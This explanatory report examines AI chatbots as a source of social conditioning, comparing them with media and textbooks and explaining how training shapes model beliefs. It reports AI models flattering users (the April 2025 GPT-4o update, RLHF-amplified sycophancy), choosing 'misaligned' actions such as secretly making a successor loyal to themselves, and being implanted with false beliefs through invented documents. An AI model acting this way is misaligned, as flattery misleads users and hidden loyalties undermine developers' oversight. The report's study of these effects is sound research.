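# AI as a source of social conditioning, and how people and AI systems shape each other's beliefs

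## What conditioning means, and the three claims at issue

Social conditioning is the way family, school, peers, religion, culture and media shape a person's beliefs and values, mostly without the person choosing it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may now belong on that list. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. People also shape these systems, which learn what to say from text that people wrote and answers that people rewarded.

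Anna, an invented example, is 45, lives in Munich, and believes that nuclear power is too dangerous to use. When she was five, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and her parents kept her out of the sandpit for weeks. At school her class read a novel about a reactor accident. In 2011 she watched the Fukushima disaster on the evening news. In 2026 she asks a chatbot whether nuclear power is safe, reads that it has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and becomes a little less sure of her belief.

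The last step may differ from the others because she chose to ask the chatbot, which she never did with her parents. But its answer came from books and articles by much the same sort of people who taught her class and reported the news. Whether the chatbot conditioned her depends on what "conditioning" means.

### Two senses of "conditioning"

Psychologists who study learning use "conditioning" for two ways in which animals, including humans, learn from events. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a module in an online psychology textbook, describes both. In classical conditioning, the animal learns to associate one stimulus with another that follows it. Ivan Pavlov repeatedly rang a bell and then fed a dog, until the dog salivated at the bell. In operant conditioning, the animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. A rat in B. F. Skinner's cage presses a lever by accident, receives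 a food pellet, and starts pressing the lever on purpose. The general rule, Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", is that animals tend to repeat behaviour with satisfying consequences and drop behaviour with unpleasant ones. A student who earns participation points for speaking up and loses them for going off topic learns the same way.

The social sense is looser. It refers to where a belief came from and to the person mostly not choosing it, but doesn't specify how they learned it. Anna's parents may have used some of Skinner's kind of conditioning, such as speaking sharply to her at the edge of the sandpit, but she also copied their worry and listened to a teacher's explanations. Noba treats learning by watching others as largely distinct from both kinds of conditioning, so copying alone falls outside the laboratory sense. From here on, this report uses "conditioning" in the social sense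 unless it names Pavlov or Skinner.

Writers on AI sometimes mix the two senses of conditioning. *Role Reversals*, a Communications of the ACM news feature on how AI changes its users, applies the term "operant conditioning" to people who pick up words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Researchers, several of them from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that people used those words more after the release, even on religious podcasts. Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers, describes the process in the same article as unconscious imitation, which is conditioning only in the social sense, although sounding clever may be a reward of sorts for saying "delve".

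### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

"Influence" is the widest of the three words. It covers anything outside a person that changes what they believe, value or do, whether or not anyone intended the change. The spread of "delve" counts as influence even though nobody argued for the word.

Persuasion changes a belief by offering reasons or evidence, true or false, that the person can examine. The chatbot's comparison with coal is persuasion, because Anna can look up the figures and ask who counted the deaths.

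Manipulation changes a belief or choice by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. If the chatbot had told Anna that only a mother who doesn't care about her children's future would still be afraid of reactors, it would have been guilt-tripping her. Guilt trips are one of the standard examples of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

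Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when reading their results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour as persuasion, so for them manipulation is one kind of persuasion. Their "rational persuasion" is close to "persuasion" as used here, except that they require sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, while the usage here includes honest mistakes. They also measure the process of manipulation separately from its outcome, which looks wise because a change of mind doesn't show which kind of influence produced it. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

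Persuasion and manipulation are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and peer pressure, which the target notices, while one that covers every non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree after hearing the first, and philosophers still dispute whether the surgeon has manipulated anyone. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the earlier framework that Akbulut and colleagues build on, calls the distinction hard to sustain in practice because many exchanges contain both.

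Much social conditioning involves neither giving people evidence nor exploiting their weaknesses. Nobody gave Anna evidence about caesium when she was five, and her parents weren't exploiting a weakness. She picked up their fear by being around them. So the question of whether AI systems manipulate people, which gets much of the attention, covers only part of the subject.

### How a language model is made, and what it means for one to believe something

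A language model, the basis of a chatbot, is an AI system that continues text. Its developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. During pretraining, the model predicts how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") so that the next prediction is a little better. This goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Whatever the model tends to assert at this stage about a subject such as nuclear power, it learned from the texts, without anyone having to write instructions about what to think.

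Developers then train the model further. In preference training, people judge the model's answers, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Two more layers shape the answers without changing the model's weights. One is a set of written instructions that the company places before the conversation. The other is the conversation itself, which the model takes in as text to continue. If Anna mentions that she grew up near Chernobyl, that sentence can change the answer she gets. This effect normally ends with the conversation, but developers often gather feedback from users and keep adjusting a model after release, so some of what people tell a chatbot can affect a later version.

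Preference training is the one place where Skinner's sense of conditioning applies almost exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which is the law of effect applied to answers instead of lever presses. But unlike food for a hungry animal, the reward is a number used to adjust the weights, and the procedure doesn't require the model to want it. Pretraining resembles Pavlov's conditioning, though less closely. An animal that already expects food when a bell rings learns nothing about a light that comes on with the bell, because the food is no surprise. Similarly, a model learns from text to the extent that it failed to predict that text.

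People dispute whether anything made this way can believe things. Here, "model belief" means a claim that a model asserts and relies on consistently across wordings and tasks, with nothing implied about experience. Reliance is the most important part of this definition because a model can repeat a claim without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model, one at a time, by training it on about 40,000 invented documents for each, mixed with ordinary web text. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. To test whether the model relied on this claim, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with it and compared its internal representation of the claim with its representation of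 true statements.

Facts from the invented documents mostly passed, unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. When the researchers merely instructed the model to treat a false fact as true, it used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That behaviour meets the definition of belief above only partly, at best.

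Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put numbers on the consistency. They worked in three fields: screening for kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles called Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. In each field they took 500 cases, and about each case they posed 16 differently worded questions and decisions. Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands behind all 16 answers and can be read as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

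log-odds(yes to j) = a_j + b_j × log-odds(z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The term a_j captures how readily the model says yes to that question in general, and b_j how strongly its belief moves the answer. If a model's answers have no common thread, no value of z will reproduce them. For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers put pairs of the remaining ones in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, reports a similar trend, with larger models passing consistency checks more often.

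This is decent evidence that the word "belief" is useful for describing strong models, at least on narrow questions with two possible answers. But it doesn't show that their beliefs are like Anna's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief could shift while it reasoned toward an answer. It is therefore safer to speak of what a model believes under given instructions, at a given point in a conversation, than of what it believes in general.

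### The three claims

The continuity claim holds that influence by AI systems is another form of social conditioning, not a new kind of thing. Its bluntest version says that a model absorbs patterns from material it didn't select, just as a child does from a family it didn't select, but people call the first result bias and the second upbringing. That states the view without arguing for it. It also compares how a model and a child learn, whereas the continuity claim is about what happens to Anna when one of them becomes her teacher. Two learners could get their opinions in the same way and still teach very differently.

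People who put it this way can allow one exception, which is that a person can stop and inspect a belief while a model cannot. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues partly support this. When the researchers told their models that they had just been trained on something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, the models mostly kept the implanted belief. But the gravity model did find its own error when asked in a different way, so "cannot" seems too strong.

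The mutual-influence claim is that people and AI systems change each other's beliefs in a repeating loop. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) define the title phrase as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". Their main example is the recommender, software that picks which posts, products or driving routes to show a user. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained recommender influences their next choices, which become training data too. In a footnote, they add that preference training creates a loop for language models, in which human feedback shapes the next model and that model influences later feedback. The definition covers every kind of behaviour, so a claim about beliefs is narrower and needs its own evidence.

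A loop also requires something that one side picked up from the other to travel back, so influence in both directions isn't enough by itself. Pedreschi and colleagues say that few studies follow the whole loop, because the usual data record what users chose but not what the system had recommended to them beforehand, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their systems. In one experiment described by Communications of the ACM, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis did observe people adjusting their behavior to a machine's training. Participants played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Players who thought that their choices would help train an AI refused unfair offers more often, at their own expense, to teach it fairness, and they kept doing so after the training ended.

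The inescapability claim is that such influence can be managed but not avoided. Whether it can be avoided depends largely on who is trying to avoid it. Anna can delete the app, but she will still read emails from colleagues who use it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't excuse any particular act of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a packed subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't justify a man shoving a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

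Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a chatbot influences its readers exactly as a newspaper's advice column does. It is never retrained, and anyone who cancels their subscription is free of its influence, even indirectly through other people. Only the continuity claim is true in this case. Now suppose the company retrains the chatbot every night on the day's conversations, and it changes minds in a way that no parent, priest or newspaper ever has. If people can still escape its influence by cancelling, only the mutual-influence claim is true. Finally, suppose a government freezes this second model, so that it learns nothing more from anyone, and installs it in every classroom, office and search engine. Only the inescapability claim is now true, because no citizen can avoid the model's influence, even though officials can still manage it by editing the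 model's instructions.

In practice, positions tend to be mixed. Pedreschi and colleagues are confident that the loop exists, but take a middle position on continuity. In their account, technology and society have always shaped each other, and librarians, friends and television advertisements recommended things long before algorithms did. They nonetheless call the new forms of the loop unprecedented, because AI has magnified five features at once: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity.

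## How family, school and media shape belief, and how strongly

To judge whether a chatbot has much influence on Anna's beliefs, we need to know how much influence her parents, her school and the evening news have had. Social scientists have measured some of these influences fairly well, and can estimate roughly how a new television channel affects an election. The influence of parents is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what Anna would have believed if different parents had raised her.

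### How people pick up beliefs from each other

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier reduce family influence to a simple formula. Parents try to pass on their belief and succeed with probability d. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the wider society, where a share q of people believe the same as the parents. Then

chance that the child shares the parents' belief = d + (1 − d) × q

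Suppose Anna's parents have a 30% chance of passing on their fear of reactors directly. If they don't, she picks up her view from someone around her, and 60% of those people share the fear. Her chance of ending up with it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. If her parents had made no attempt, it would still be 60%. So where most people agree with the parents, a child's agreement with them is weak evidence of their influence.

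Copying one person at random, over and over, leaves the balance of opinion in a large population roughly where it was. Conformist copying doesn't. It means adopting the majority view more often than its share would predict, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, describe it like this:

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people who hold a belief now, p′ is the share in the next round, and D is the strength of conformity. The share stays the same when D is 0, and when D is 1 people behave as if each of them asked three others at random and adopted the majority view. If 60% of a large town fears reactors and D is 1, the share rises to 65%, then 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, even though nobody has learned anything about reactors. The formula shows what conformity would do at a given strength, but it doesn't measure how conformist people are.

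People sometimes conform in public without changing their beliefs. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. They gave it far less often when Asch let them write their answers privately, which suggests that many of them feared disapproval but still believed what they saw. The desire for approval can still shape beliefs in the long run, because children hear only what people say aloud.

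People also believe those who seem knowledgeable. This is often sensible, as when Anna couldn't measure the caesium in a sandpit herself, but people tend not to adjust enough for what the expert has to gain. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and even people who knew this didn't correct for it enough. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan use this result to explain how a television channel might persuade viewers who know its slant.

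Repetition can make a statement more believable even when no authority backs it. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and students rated those as more likely to be true each time, while their ratings of new statements stayed about level. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

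Finally, schools and media shape belief by selecting what people see. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, counted words in China's high school politics textbooks before and after a reform. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads, which the old books had left out rather than denied.

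### Heavy viewers and light viewers

In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner began to study how years of heavy television viewing affect people's view of the world. His cultivation theory holds that viewers gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, for instance as more violent than it is. According to Museum.tv's *Audience Research*, most earlier researchers had looked for the effects of single messages or genres, whereas Gerbner studied television as a whole.

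Researchers usually ask people how much they watch and what they believe, then correlate the answers. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 3,842 such results from 406 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.107. This is small, since its square implies that viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences between people's beliefs. If viewing and belief both follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half of the population lean towards television's version of the world more than the median person does, compared with 47% of the lighter-viewing half. The correlation has barely changed over five decades, although television has changed enormously. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) did the same for social media and found an average correlation of 0.123 across 460 results.

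These correlations may overstate television's influence, because frightened people may stay at home and watch more of it. They may also understate that influence, because light viewers talk to heavy viewers and may pick up television's version of the world second-hand. A larger sample would not show which error is bigger. So although 0.1 is a decent summary of how closely viewing and belief are related, it is weak evidence of the effect of viewing on belief.

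### A soap opera, a textbook and a news channel

Better evidence comes from cases where a new influence reached different places at different times, for reasons largely unrelated to what people there already believed.

In Brazil the new influence was Rede Globo, a television network with a virtual monopoly on soap operas, or novelas. Most Brazilians watched the 8 pm novela. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the fact that Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. The characters had far smaller families than the viewers. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 novelas, 72% had no children and 21% had one, while Brazil's fertility rate in 1970 was 5.8 children per woman.

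Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the main results. Coverage by Globo's television signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, an effect comparable to that of 1.6 more years of schooling. Over twenty years, this would mean one fewer birth for every ten women. Brazil's fertility rate halved between 1970 and 1991, and the signal explains only about 7% of that decline.

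La Ferrara and her co-authors also tested whether the novelas themselves were responsible. An earlier draft of their paper showed that births in an area started falling only after Globo arrived. A rival network that relied on imported shows had no significant effect. Globo's effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's main characters. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including a current character's name, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The names are good evidence that viewers copied something from the novelas. Whether they also copied the characters' family size is less certain, though the age results suggest they did.

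The Chinese textbook reform is closer to deliberate conditioning, because the government announced that it wanted to shape students' views. Provinces adopted the new politics books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students who entered high school one year apart could have different books. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. In provinces that switched, they compared students who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. To cancel out any general change in young people's opinions, they subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that hadn't switched in those years.

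The new books made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic and doubt free markets more. These views shifted by around 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. But three years of lessons did not significantly change how students saw their national identity. Attitudes on the environment moved slightly against the government's wishes, but the change was not statistically significant.

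The students were unlikely to be only reciting what they had learned to say. Cantoni and colleagues point out that answers varied widely, that more students gave the police a 2 out of 5 for trust than a 5, and that trust in banks and charities, which the textbooks weren't promoting, did not rise. A bigger worry is that only 18.6% of the students responded to the survey, although a later follow-up on paper, with a 78% response rate among students who had skipped the first survey, gave broadly similar results. The effect on students elsewhere could also be smaller or larger, because Peking University students probably learned their textbooks better than most but have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

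To compare results like these, economists calculate a persuasion rate. It is the share of people who came to agree with a message, out of those whom it reached and who would not have agreed anyway:

persuasion rate = rise in the share who agree / (extra share reached × share who would not have agreed anyway)

A textbook reaches everyone in the class, so the extra share reached is 1. If 40 of 100 students would have trusted officials anyway and the new book raises this to 45, it has persuaded 5 of the remaining 60, or about 8%. That was the median rate in the Chinese study, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20%.

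Television's influence depends greatly on the size of its audience. Fox News, a conservative American news channel, started in October 1996, and by 2000 cable companies offered it in about 20% of towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in those without it. They estimate this effect at 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election. The towns that got Fox News had not been drifting towards the Republicans beforehand.

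DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers, counting everyone who remembered watching it in the past week. The figure rises to 11 to 28% when they count only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour block in a week, because the same votes are then attributed to a much smaller audience. The word "persuaded" is slightly misleading, since Fox News also raised turnout, and some of the extra Republican votes probably came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home. DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect in an earlier draft, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact size.

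Cantoni and colleagues describe their persuasion rates as large relative to those for media, citing the 3 to 8% for Fox News. Their rates are no longer larger than Fox News's under the stricter measure of its audience. Schoolbooks and television both seem able to persuade a noticeable minority of the people they reach, but it is much less clear which is stronger.

### Why election campaigns do so little

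In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) conclude that the best estimate of a canvasser's effect on which candidate people choose is zero, even though a canvasser, unlike a broadcaster, can answer voters' questions. They pooled 40 existing field experiments, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. The average effect was zero in both sets. Most of this evidence concerns letters, phone calls and visits. Their best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, but it is based on fewer experiments.

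Campaign contact has an average effect of zero, with exceptions. Contact many months before an election often changed people's stated choice when researchers asked them straight away, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns also did better when they spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. In one state, a canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find such voters, and Kalla and Broockman report that this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting would have.

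Time can explain at most part of why schools persuade more than canvassers do. A doorstep conversation lasts minutes and a high school course lasts three years. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that this intensity, together with the greater pliability of young people, could explain the difference. But party labels may also matter, because campaign contact does change votes in primaries and in referendums on particular laws, where there is no party label next to each option.

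Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election, the party label tells most voters which side they are on. By the last weeks, voters have also heard both sides' arguments many times and kept what they want from them, so one more leaflet adds very little. The Chinese reform, by contrast, replaced the old textbook, and Globo had hardly any competition in making novelas for many years. The Fox News results also fit this explanation, since the effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels.

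So the amount of competition from other views may matter as much as the length of exposure, but it isn't decisive on its own. Peking University students could read other views online and knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, but the textbooks still changed their attitudes. Students who followed foreign media did not respond significantly differently from those who didn't.

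How long an effect lasts is separate from how long it took to produce. The Fox News effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, but the channel was still broadcasting, so we learn little about what would have happened if the broadcasts had stopped. The textbook study is better evidence of lasting change because the Chinese students answered the survey up to nearly four years after leaving school.

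### Why slow influence is hard to measure

Slow influences often reach everyone. The share of Brazilian households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Researchers starting in 1991 would have had few people without television to compare with the rest, and those few would have been unusual in other ways, such as being poor or living far from a town.

People also choose what they watch. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had recently watched Fox News called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of those who hadn't. The channel could have attracted Republicans, persuaded viewers to become Republicans, or both, and the percentages alone cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore compared towns that could get the channel with towns that couldn't, rather than comparing viewers with non-viewers.

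Even when a comparison is possible, the effect in any one year may be tiny. A change of half a percentage point in the chance of giving birth is too small to detect in a survey of a few hundred women. La Ferrara and colleagues needed census data covering 3,475 areas and more than twenty years to find it, during a period when births were falling almost everywhere anyway.

A more awkward problem is that this kind of study only works when an influence changes abruptly, as when a channel arrives in one town and not the next, or one year group gets a new book. Religion, language and family habits rarely change like that. Parents also pass on genes, so a child's resemblance to them may not be learned. The best-measured influences are therefore the new and sudden ones, and some of the strongest may not have been measured well.

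### What a fair comparison needs

The results so far differ in almost everything that could affect their size.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Delay before measurement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | Years of television | Beliefs about the world | None, viewing continued | Correlation of 0.107 |
| La Ferrara and colleagues | Years of Globo coverage | Births | None, coverage continued | 0.5 points lower chance of a birth per year |
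| Cantoni and colleagues | Three years of lessons | Political attitudes | Up to nearly four years | Around 10–20% of a standard deviation where significant |
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Up to four years of Fox News | Votes | None, broadcasts continued | 0.4–0.7 points more for Republicans |
| Kalla and Broockman | A letter, call or visit | Choice of candidate | Varies, up to election day | About zero on election day |

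The choice of outcome alone can greatly change an estimate of how strongly media shape belief. Cantoni and colleagues mention a study of an independent Russian television station that opposed the government. The station persuaded 8% of its audience when the outcome was voting for the opposition parties it supported, but 65% when the outcome was opposition to the pro-government party. Someone could therefore cite the same study to show that television is weak or that it is powerful.

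A study's result also depends on what the comparison group received. The Chinese students who missed the new textbooks had the old ones, which also taught politics as the state saw it. So the study measures the difference between two official curricula, not the effect of three years of political teaching compared with none. A canvassing experiment compares people who were visited with people who weren't, but both groups can see the campaign on television.

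A fair comparison between AI and older influences therefore has to match the outcome, the length of exposure and the delay before measurement. To learn whether ten minutes with a chatbot change people's votes more than ten minutes with a canvasser, researchers need to ask both groups the same question after the same number of weeks and at the same distance from election day. To compare chatbots with the textbooks, they would have to follow people through three years of regular chatbot use and survey them again years after it ended.

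## How people shape what AI systems believe

What a chatbot tells Anna about nuclear power depends on a huge number of people, most of whom weren't thinking about chatbots when they influenced its answer. Nobody decides that answer the way officials decided what went into China's new politics textbooks, or the way Globo's scriptwriters decided how many children their characters had. People influence it by five routes, which differ greatly in speed.

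| Route | Who does the shaping | How fast it acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone whose writing ends up in the training data, and the developers who select it | Months | Until a new model replaces the old one, though later training can weaken it |
| Preference training | Raters, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers | Weeks to months | Until the next round of training |
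| Written rules | Mostly company staff | Hours as instructions, weeks to months through training | Until the company changes the instructions or retrains the model |
| Planted claims | Developers, researchers, governments, campaigners | Days by further training, unpredictable through the web | As long as the model or the web page stays in use |
| The conversation | One user, and whatever the model reads along the way | Seconds | Until the conversation ends, or longer if the chatbot has a memory |

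### The text a model learns from

Whoever controls a country's press also controls part of what models learn about that country. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models' answers were more favourable to governments when given in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They call this result correlational because such countries also differ in other ways, so they studied China more closely. They found text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated in datasets used to train language models. They then gave an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) extra pretraining on this kind of text, and its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more positive.

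The extra pretraining is the best evidence that the text itself has an effect. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose makers mostly keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues could only compare those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more positive about China's leaders. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced the models they covered. Many other states' media also end up in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, identifies such material in pretraining data across 136 countries and 114 languages.

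A fairly small amount of text can affect a model's behavior if all of it concerns one subject. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", meaning that it went against what the developers wanted. An example was secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%, while adding documents in which they behave badly raised it to 51%.

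The invented documents described situations much like those in the questions, which makes the result less surprising. But Tice and colleagues also used questions for which they had written no documents. The good examples still lowered misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, and the bad examples made no difference.

All the models then went through the same later training, including preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one. So the effects of early training text can last through later training, but not always in the expected direction. The models were small, and the multiple-choice questions measured only what a model predicts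 an AI assistant will do, which is one kind of belief.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose Anna writes that reactors are too dangerous and asks whether she is right. The model drafts two answers. Answer A agrees with her, and answer B politely brings up the comparison with coal. Developers show many such pairs to raters and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for turning scores into choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

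P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a rater prefers A to B. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. To stop it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The weight of this penalty is called β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this problem, and for two answers it comes down to

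new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the gap by ten, so the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A chatbot that agreed with Anna half the time now agrees with her 98% of the time, even though the raters chose the other answer in 40% of cases.

This happens because training favors high-scoring answers rather than reproducing the split among the raters, so it can amplify a majority preference. The parameter β controls how much of the minority view remains. If β were 1, the chatbot would agree with Anna 60% of the time, matching the raters. At 0.1, even a 52% preference among raters leads to odds of more than 2 to 1 in favor of the majority view.

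The result also depends on the old odds. If the chatbot had started with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing with Anna, the same training would raise it to about 0.6%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is already sure of its answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, should therefore be worst where the model is unsure. Their proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training falls short of both, so 58 to 1 is better read as a sign of which way training pushes the model than as a forecast.

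Shapira and colleagues tested whether raters prefer agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of replies grew, and fell on the others. Selecting for high scores can therefore amplify a mild preference for truth as well as one for flattery, and it reduced sycophancy on most of these questions.

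People who rate AI answers may prefer agreement because it sounds kind, even when they don't share the user's opinion, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture from the second reason that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up buttons collect ratings in this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

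On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an even earlier company statement that blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

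Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the written instructions placed before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

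This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much the clicks contributed compared with the other changes. But the main facts are unflattering to the company, which makes them easier to believe, and they fit the arithmetic above quite well. People tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, and that was enough to make the model sycophantic even if nobody at OpenAI wanted that and no user asked for it.

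### Whose opinions models express

Sycophancy can push users in opposite directions, leading a chatbot to tell someone who fears nuclear reactors that they are dangerous and someone who trusts them that they are perfectly safe. A latent bias is a slant in a model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for. It comes from the model's training, so it tends to push everyone the same way.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) looked for such slants by asking models the kind of questions pollsters ask people. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, and the model's answers expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. They reflected only the dominant view, without the disagreement found in any real group of people. Preference training can remove minority views even when the majority is modest, as the 60% example shows, though a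 slant in the training text or in the choice of raters could have contributed to this result.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had a range of popular models describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, then analysed how favourable each description was. Models from different parts of the world differed in how favourably they described the same people. American models also differed from each other on progressive values, and Chinese models made for an international audience differed from those made for domestic use.

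The title slightly overstates the evidence. The same model, with the same creators, also judged people differently depending on the language of the question, so part of the slant probably comes from what people have written in each language. Differences among American models are better evidence of the companies' own influence, because these companies presumably train on much of the same English text.

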